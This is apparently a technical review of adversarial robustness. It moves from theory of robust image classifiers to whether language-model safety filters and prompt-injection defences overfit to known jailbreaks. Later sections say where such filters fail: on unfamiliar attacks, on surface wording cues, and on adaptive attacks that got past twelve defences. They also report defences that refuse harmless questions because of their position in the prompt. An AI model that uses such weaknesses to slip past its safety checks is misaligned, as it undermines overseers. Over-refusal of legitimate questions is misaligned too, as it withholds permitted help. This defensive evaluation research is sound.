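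The robust classifier needs more examples as the number of features, d, grows. If the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example remains just enough for ordinary accuracy, but the robust classifier needs about 15 examples for a million features, 120 for 100 million and 1,100 for 10 billion. With each hundredfold increase in d, the multiplier gets closer to ten, because the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d.

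A better learning algorithm could not avoid this cost. The proof considers class centres drawn at random, with each coordinate from a normal distribution with a variance of 1:

1. After n examples, let z be the best estimate of the centre of the +1 class. The centre of the other class is then at −z.
2. Given those examples, new inputs from the two classes are spread around z and −z in the same way.
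3. The attacker subtracts z from every +1 input and adds z to every −1 input. Both classes are now spread around zero in the same way, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

The attacker can do this as long as no coordinate of z is larger than ε. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the coordinates of z have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is typically about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2 ln d). Since σ² grows in proportion to √d, this lower bound matches the simple method's requirement except for constants and a factor of log d. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because the same change defeats every classifier trained on those examples.

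In Tsipras and colleagues' task with 10,000 weak features, the most accurate classifier was vulnerable even with unlimited data. Here, enough data removes the vulnerability, because a change of 0.25 is too small to reverse features that average 1 or −1.

The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second task in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can round each feature to the nearer of these values, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so the researchers added a similar fixed rounding layer to an MNIST network, which then needed far fewer examples to become robust. Such a layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

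On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This agrees with the theory, which describes only how the number of images needed grows and cannot predict how many CIFAR-10 would need.

### Robust overfitting

Some of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from training for too long. In ordinary deep learning, test loss usually keeps falling, or at least does not rise much, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept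 falling. They call this robust overfitting.

It occurred on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test error in percent, and each limit applies to every pixel value.

| Dataset | Limit | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The final ImageNet figure is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. The effect on CIFAR-10 was smaller when the limit was on the total length of the change, with robust error rising from 28.4% to 31.1%.

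These results changed how researchers judged newer defences. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary error against robust error, was one of the best at the time, with a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end of training, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, with the same network design and attack, had a robust error of 42.3% when they kept the network from its best epoch. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES had therefore come from stopping training early.

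Choosing the best epoch by its test error makes a result look better than it is. To measure this bias, the researchers held out 1,000 training images and stopped training when robust error on them was lowest. For a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch that was best on the test set. The bias is small, and early stopping works without using the test images. But the developer has to attack the held-out images, because accuracy on unaltered images would not show when robust error starts to rise.

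Other common remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping when training ran to the end. With the same small network, the final robust error was 55.2% with a penalty on squared weights, 49.1% with blending pairs of images and their labels, and 48.8% with hiding random patches of the training images. Larger networks had lower robust error both at their best epoch and at the end, but their error still rose between the two. Reducing the learning rate more gradually only made this rise smoother.

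Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier labelled, did help, and robust error at the best epoch fell to 40.2%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' explanation, but robust error varied so much from epoch to epoch that it averaged 47.1% at the end of training.

Early stopping removes about 8 of the 51 points of robust error that remain on CIFAR-10 after full training. These results are from 2020, and later models have done better. PGD errors are also only lower bounds on the true robust error.

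### Explanations for robust overfitting

In adversarial training, the altered images change whenever the network changes. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the altered images become harder to learn from. At several points during adversarial training, they used the current network to alter all the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, without adversarial training, and measured its error on the altered test images.

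On CIFAR-10, the new network's error rose from 3.6% with altered images from the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% with those from the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Robust overfitting began over the same period. On MNIST, there was no robust overfitting and the error stayed low throughout. When the researchers varied weight decay on CIFAR-10, settings with a smaller robust generalisation gap also produced altered images that were easier to learn from.

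The new networks started from random weights and faced no further attack, so they could not have inherited the first network's overfitting directly. Tian and Mao also found that the changes to the images became smaller late in training but pointed in more varied directions. They prove a bound on the error that is lower when the changes vary less. These results are evidence that the altered images matter, but they don't establish that the images cause robust overfitting. An overfitted network might produce changes that are hard to learn from, so the difficulty could be a result of robust overfitting as well as a cause.

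Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that belong to more than one class, as wheels do to cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they raise the scores for both car and truck. This is still useful early in training, when the loss under attack is high. Once the loss is low, training on an image of a car penalises any remaining score for "truck", and the researchers propose that the network reduces this penalty by relying less on wheels. It then has to recognise a car from features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. If an attack disguises the roof in a new image, the network has fewer other features to use.

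To measure shared features, they recorded how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the score for the correct class. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and compared the averages between classes. In a 200-epoch run, the classes shared more features up to the 108th epoch, when robust accuracy was highest, and far fewer by the end.

Their explanation also suggests a remedy, knowledge distillation, in which a second network provides soft labels. These might give a picture of a car a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.08 for "truck". The network being trained can then keep using wheels, which both classes share, without a large penalty. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with this method. In their own distillation experiment, the classes shared about as many features at the end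 of training as at the best epoch.

This is also a correlation, and soft labels could help for other reasons, such as making the network less likely to memorise a label that is wrong or no longer quite fits the altered image. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that uses different features will also produce different altered images. Tian and Mao point out that two earlier explanations seem to contradict each other, since one attributes robust overfitting to fitting examples with a high loss under attack and the other to fitting examples with a low loss. They add that the remedies proposed so far reduce robust error by only a few points, which suggests that robust overfitting has several causes.

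### The law of robustness

Another line of theory concerns how large a model has to be to fit its training data robustly. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a model's output can change per unit of change in the input. If a model fits noisy values at nearby inputs, its output has to change steeply between them, so its L is large.

Under the law of robustness, fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it alone. In Bubeck and Sellke's version, which makes some assumptions about the inputs, keeping L bounded takes at least on the order of n × d parameters for n examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million. Rice and colleagues' finding that larger networks were more robust is consistent with this.

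But the law concerns how smoothly a model fits its training data, and does not directly cover its robust error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for models that predict a number and whose error is measured by the squared loss.

They first show that fitting noise guarantees a gap. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.25, so no model can have an average loss below 0.25 on new data. A model has a training loss of 0.01, which is an error of 0.1 on a typical training example. If L is 2 and the attacker can move an input by 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. The robust training loss is then at most (0.1 + 0.2)² = 0.09. Robust loss on new data is at least 0.25, so the robust generalisation gap is at least 0.16. In general:

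robust generalisation gap ≥ noise variance − (√training loss + L × attack size)²

This gap comes from fitting the noise and doesn't require an attacker. In the example, the guaranteed gap would be 0.24 without an attack. A stronger attack weakens the bound because it may raise the robust training loss. The bound is also useless if the data contain no noise.

More and colleagues then use the gap to show that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate earlier work found without an attacker. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound puts almost no limit on a network for photographs. When they consider only models with a small robust loss, the bound on L does depend on the size of the attack. The results connect the two theories but don't explain the size of the gap Rice and colleagues measured.

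### Reliance on backgrounds

Small pixel changes can reverse a feature such as coat texture but barely affect the background. Adversarial training therefore penalises reliance on the texture but not on the background.

Adversarial training can even increase reliance on the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows why with a linear model. Suppose the correct prediction is the value of a core feature, and a spurious feature always has the same value in training. A model can then predict perfectly in training by giving the core feature a weight of 1, or by giving each feature a weight of 0.5.

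An attacker who can change the input by a total length of ε can move the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. If the spurious feature then reverses, the second model predicts 0 for every input.

The result changes if the limit of ε applies to each feature separately. The attacker can then change both features by ε, so both models' predictions move by ε and the second has no advantage. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a model can predict perfectly by giving the spurious feature a weight of a third and ignoring the core feature. Its prediction then moves by only ε/3, so adversarial training favours the spurious feature.

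Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with a limit on the total length of the change and half with a limit on the change to each pixel value. In one test, they replaced the background behind each object with one from either the same class or a random class. A bigger difference in accuracy between the two indicates more reliance on backgrounds. This difference was bigger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with the total-length limit and five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit. At one setting, the random background reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

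They also trained a new final layer for each network on Waterbirds. All ten networks with the first kind of limit had a wider accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary networks did, as did six of the ten with the second.

The effect seems specific to shifts that break a spurious correlation. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on each shifted test by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on images with added noise or blur, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet. ObjectNet changes the objects' rotation and the viewpoint as well as the background, so backgrounds may not account for all of that difference.

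A spurious feature can also make a classifier harder to attack if the feature still predicts the class at test time. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green, with each colour usually matching one of two groups of classes. Networks trained with a stronger correlation between tint and group were more accurate under attack on test images with the same correlation. This apparent robustness would disappear if someone changed the tint.

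### When adversarial training reduces reliance on a spurious feature

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) qualifies this trade-off. It analyses a simpler procedure than adversarial training. The procedure trains a linear classifier on unaltered data, uses it to alter the data once, and trains a second classifier on the result. The paper finds that limiting how much each feature can be altered can make the second classifier more accurate when the spurious correlation breaks, provided that the correlation is moderate, or that it is strong but the core feature separates the classes more easily.

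A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label. The spurious feature has the same size but points toward the label in only 70% of examples, so its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The attacker shifts both features by 0.2 against the label. The core average falls 20%, from 1 to 0.8, while the spurious average falls 50%, from 0.4 to 0.2. The spurious feature is therefore less useful relative to the core feature when the model trains on the altered data.

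If the spurious feature is twice as large as the core one and predicts the correct label for 95% of examples, its average falls from 1.8 to 1.6, or by 11%, compared with 20% for the core feature. This makes the spurious feature more useful to the classifier, relative to the core one, than it was before.

These results agree with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that the size of the spurious feature matters when there is a limit on how much the adversary can change each feature. Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions with standard adversarial training, but only on artificial data built to match the theory. A developer working with real photographs usually wouldn't know which case applies, and would have to measure accuracy on unusual backgrounds separately.

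### When there are few training examples

Adversarial training normally reduces robust error for the attack it trains on if there is enough data, but it can increase that error when data is scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows this increase for "directed attacks", which remove information about the class without changing the true label. Examples include covering part of an object, blurring a moving bird or putting it in shadow. People can usually see these changes, unlike faint pixel noise.

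In their theoretical task, the first feature is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the other 999 features are random noise with variance 1. The attacker can move the first feature by up to 4.5 towards zero, which never changes its sign. A classifier that used only the first feature would therefore be perfectly robust.

Suppose there are only 50 training examples. Random noise then separates them easily, and the maximum-margin classifier combines the first feature with a direction in the noise that happens to fit the training labels. Every training example lies 6 from the boundary along the first feature and about 4.5 along the noise direction, and the classifier weights the two in proportion to these distances.

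Adversarial training changes the first feature to 1.5 but does not change the noise, so the proportions become 1.5 and 4.5, and the classifier now relies mainly on noise. The table gives its approximate error on new examples, calculated from the paper's formula.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 2% | 31% |

This resembles the way a network memorises exceptions instead of learning the core feature. Here the attack makes the core feature look weak during training, so the network can fit the examples more easily by memorising their noise. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, when there are fewer examples than noise features, robust error rises steadily with the size of the attack used in training.

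The same thing happened with real images. One test used a version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds and let the attacker brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training increased robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it with more. With 20 images, the attack changed the network's answer slightly less often after adversarial training, but the network made many more mistakes on unaltered images. When the attacker blurred the bird instead, adversarial training did harm with 20 images but helped with 50. The pattern also appeared when the attacker covered a small square of each CIFAR-10 image.

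Searching harder for the worst position of the square during training worsened results on small datasets, because the attack then covered the useful parts of the image more reliably. Early stopping did not prevent this.

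## Do filters for language-model prompts overfit to known attacks?

Many language-model services put a filter in front of the model, a classifier that checks each prompt, and block the prompts it labels harmful. An attacker can change every word of a prompt as long as it still gets the answer they want, whereas in most work on images the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Developers can't train against every possible rewording, so they mostly train filters on attacks that people have already collected.

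### What the filters learn from

Harmful prompts include direct requests for dangerous material, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is written to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a document or email for the model to read. Some filters, such as Meta's LlamaGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are language models trained further to judge whether a prompt is harmful. Others are probes, small classifiers whose input is a language model's internal activity as it processes the prompt.

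*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists 10,500 training examples for Google's ShieldGemma, 86,759 for the Allen Institute's WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. But a large training set can still contain few kinds of attack, because people tend to collect attacks in batches that share a format or a method. Harmful and harmless prompts also often come from different sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 17 public datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

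New kinds of attack enter the training data only after someone has noticed them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records. Over the next three months, monitoring found threats that got past it, and the researchers chose six kinds to add to its training.

### A large drop on newly written prompts

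In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the large drops reflect overfitting to public benchmarks, or contamination, the presence of test prompts in the training data.

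A third explanation is that the new prompts are unlike anything in training. If the public prompts are a fair, unseen sample of the training distribution, the drop is part of the gap caused by the shift in inputs, and overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense can't explain it. If a developer trained on those prompts, the 91.0% partly measures performance on training data. Choosing between these explanations first requires checking how much of the drop comes from the test itself.

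### The effect of class balance

Young's scores combine harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets mix them in very different proportions. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful. The public set appears to contain 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. (The sources in the paper's table add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The extra 100 are harmless public prompts, which the paper's other counts leave out.)

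Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful prompts and passes 99% of harmless ones in both the public and new sets. It classifies 640 + 495 = 1,135 of the 1,300 public prompts correctly, or 87%. (With the extra 100 harmless prompts, this would be 88%.) On the new set it gets about 118 of 145 right, or 81%. Its accuracy falls by 6 points only because a larger share of the new prompts are harmful, and this drop is almost as large as Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's. The accuracy of a filter that passes everything would fall from 38% to 7%, while that of a filter that blocks everything would rise from 62% to 93%.

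A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young doesn't report one, so the last two columns of the table give estimates based on the overall figures. These estimates assume that each filter passes the ten new harmless prompts as often as it passes harmless prompts in general. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
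|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 25 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |

Class balance explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy. This filter passes almost everything, so it loses accuracy when most of the harmless prompts are removed. Class balance explains none of Qwen3Guard's drop, because that filter's estimated detection rate fell by at least 53 points. The 53-point figure assumes that Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked all ten new harmless prompts, which gives the highest possible detection rate on the new set.

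With so few new prompts, the detection rates in the last column are uncertain by about 8 points either way. That hardly matters for Qwen3Guard, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's true drop could be zero or twice what Young measured. The uncertainty is greater if similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

A filter with a small drop can also be a poor filter. Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best by this measure. It scored 56.2% on the public prompts, less than the 62% a filter would get by blocking everything. It caught 49.9% of harmful prompts overall and let 12.5% through, so more than a third of its replies to harmful prompts must have contained no verdict that Young's program could read. It answered 11.1% of all prompts instead of classifying them.

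### Difficulty and contamination

The new prompts may be harder for any filter, whatever its training data. Averaged over the filters, the error was 77% to 97% in the five new categories that Young lists, 55% to 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks, and 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed. The annotators agreed closely on which of the new prompts were harmful, but prompts that are clear to an expert can still be hard for a filter.

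The three filters that did best on the public prompts rank in reverse order on the new ones. Qwen3Guard falls from first to last of the three, about 14 points behind Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although the 8-point gap between Qwen3Guard and WildGuard could be. If scores fell only because the new prompts were harder, the filters that did best on the public prompts should usually still do best. The reversal therefore suggests that Qwen3Guard relies more than the other two on something specific to the public prompts.

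Young may also have scored Qwen3Guard's answers incorrectly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third verdict, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in the filter's strict mode and safe in its loose mode. Young's description of the scoring program mentions only safe and unsafe labels. If Qwen3Guard labelled many of the new prompts controversial and the program didn't count these as blocked, the estimate of 30% is too low.

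Contamination is plausible because developers train filters on public benchmarks. Sangfor, for example, added benchmark samples to its own data. The usual check is to look for long runs of words that appear in both the training and test data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) does this for a filter that monitors AI agents. Short phrases overlapped, as they would in any two collections of English text, but no run of ten words appeared in both. This check can't detect paraphrased test prompts, and outsiders can't run it when the training data is private. *TRACE* lists Qwen3Guard's training data only as in-house, and Young says the results can't prove contamination.

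### How the ImageNet replication separated the causes

Researchers faced the same problem with image classifiers. By 2019, they had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. Choosing designs and settings by their test scores can produce networks that suit those test images, even if nobody trains on the images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for this effect by collecting new test images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

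"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, it took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid annotators nearly the same task, and chose 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, it drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original came from. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

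They divided this drop into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the difference between the score on the old test images and the score on unlimited new images from the same distribution. Tuning to the old test images increases it.
- The distribution gap comes from any difference between the old and new collection procedures.
- The sampling gap comes from the chance selection of the new images.

The sampling gap was too small to matter, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. To separate the other two gaps, Recht and colleagues compared many networks developed over the decade. The networks' ranking stayed almost the same on the new images, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of tuning had mostly produced networks suited to the old images,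 the later networks' advantage should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. Tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, although it could still have lowered every network's accuracy by the same number of points.

The more likely cause was that the new images were slightly harder. For each image, Recht and colleagues had measured the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They then made three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test images, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest agreement, 3.2 points lower on the middle set and 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched ImageNet's own level of agreement. The choice of which images to include, which seemed like a minor detail of data cleaning, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

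Even that matching was flawed, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured agreement was partly luck. The pool contained many unclear pictures, and some of them matched ImageNet's clearer pictures only because they happened to get generous annotators. In a simple model of theirs, true agreement averages 60% for ImageNet and 50% for the pool. With ten annotators per image, the matched set's true agreement averages only 57%.

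Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 annotators per image and found 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replication, so the two sets had not been well matched for difficulty. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained, so most of the apparent failure to generalise came from the poor matching.

A similar study of prompt filters would need two new sets of prompts. One would be collected by the same procedure as an existing benchmark, with the same share of harmless prompts, and the other would contain unfamiliar attacks. Suppose a filter catches 91% of the harmful prompts in the benchmark, 85% of those in the matching new set and 30% of the unfamiliar attacks. If the benchmark and the matching set are equally difficult, tuning and contamination could account for at most about 6 points of the drop. The other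 55 points would come from the change in the kind of attack, including any difference in difficulty. With about 2,400 harmful prompts in each set, the study could measure each rate to within two points.

Young's new prompts resemble only the unfamiliar set in this design. The study has no equivalent of the middle set, so it can't show how much of Qwen3Guard's drop comes from having seen the public benchmarks or been tuned to them.

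Choosing settings by test score also affects reported results for filters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calculates its Chinese and multilingual averages from the higher of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores on each benchmark. Someone filtering new prompts would have to choose a mode without knowing which would do better.

### Holding out whole datasets

Another way to control for difficulty is to keep the test data the same and change the training data. If a filter does well on a dataset after training on other prompts from it, but badly when the whole dataset is left out of training, prompt difficulty can't explain the difference.

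Fomin trained and tested probes on 17 datasets, which contain about 105,000 prompts in total. Each probe was a linear classifier that took a language model's activations at the end of the user's message as input. Fomin first tested the probes in the usual way, by mixing the datasets and holding out random prompts. He then held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the other 16.

Fomin's main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on how many prompts of each kind the test contains, so it avoids the problem with Young's accuracies. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The probe therefore put the harmless prompt above the malicious one in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.4%. For the four models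 Fomin compared, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Part of this fall may come from how Fomin combined the results. A different probe scored each held-out dataset, and scores from two probes may not be on quite the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell. The table shows the six datasets that came with their own test prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, same dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, whole dataset held out (%) |
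|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little, especially for deepset, which had only 116 test prompts. When the probe hadn't trained on any Enron prompts, which are ordinary office emails, it wrongly flagged about 17% of them.

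Accuracy averaged 80.6% across the 17 held-out datasets but ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. If the datasets were a random sample of the data a filter might receive, the average would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, despite the 105,000 prompts. Results also varied between language models. On one dataset of prompt injections, the probe caught 98.9% of the injections with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

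Fomin tested whether the probes could be recognising datasets instead of attacks. A classifier using the same internal activity from Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time. But removing the information that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing the same amount of random information made almost no difference. The signals that identify the dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, but none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

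He also identified 14 features that predicted the label only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the AUC by just 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place. He therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

### More varied training data

Training on a variety of sources seems to matter a lot for how well filters work on new kinds of prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on only one harmless dataset and one harmful one. The probes were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two datasets. On two other harmful datasets, they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts, depending on the language model and the training data.

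Wang and colleagues and Fomin both tested probes with Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of the AdvBench prompts, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 7.5% or 29%, and Fomin's caught 42.8%. The probes differed in other ways, so the variety of training data may not explain the whole improvement, and Fomin's probe still missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts.

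Some detectors do generalise to attacks they haven't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained it with each of four attack families left out in turn. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. This was an easier test than Fomin's because all four families had the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so only the attacks were unfamiliar.

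Changing a probe's input can also help. Wang and colleagues found that language models, when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, judged at least 96.5% of them correctly, including prompts from datasets on which the probes had failed. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's prompt with an instruction to classify it, then applied the probe to the model's activity. This raised the AUC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. An instruction to sort prompts into meaningless categories worked as well as one that named malicious and benign prompts, so the gain seems to come from asking for any classification.

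Holding out whole datasets still doesn't measure adversarial shift. Fomin notes this limit and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences.

### Which cues the filters use

A filter's failure on held-out datasets shows that it has learned something that doesn't carry over, but not what it has learned. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite harmful prompts so that they asked for something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length the same. A probe that detected harmful meaning should not have flagged the new versions, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When Wang and colleagues then paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

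The probes were therefore responding largely to how the prompts were phrased. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from its training datasets. An easy cue was enough to separate the two classes, as with simplicity bias in image networks.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar cues in defences against prompt injection. Some of these defences are separate filters. Others, such as StruQ and SecAlign, train the language model itself to ignore or refuse injected instructions. In their training data, the attack often comes late in the prompt. To test whether position alone could cause a refusal, the researchers put two harmless questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

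| Model | Defence | First question refused (%) | Second question refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The undefended models treated questions in the first and second positions almost alike, so the defence training caused the difference. With StruQ, Llama-3 answered 60% of the first questions correctly but only 5% of the second. The size of the effect depends on the questions. On a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems, Llama-3 with StruQ refused none of the first questions and 13.3% of the second.

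Li and colleagues also tested filters on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Their first comparison used 113 of these prompts and a separate collection of almost 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The filter LakeraGuard refused 58.5% of the first set and 9.1% of the second. We can't attribute the 49-point difference to the words alone, because the sets could differ in many other ways.

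A better test removes the words from the same 113 prompts. The table gives the percentage that each filter refused.

| Filter | With the words | Without the words |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 87.6 | 86.7 |

In this test, the words account for only about 11 points of LakeraGuard's refusals, but ProtectAIv2's refusals fell by 30 points. Deepset refused only one prompt fewer, so its very high rate of false refusals must have another cause. The controlled results still show that some filters react to individual words, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

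These two experiments used only harmless prompts, so they measured false refusals, not missed attacks. A filter that relies on certain words may also miss attacks without them, but testing this would require removing those words from real attacks without changing the attacks' purpose. If the filter used the words as one cue among several, it would refuse too many harmless prompts but still catch most attacks.
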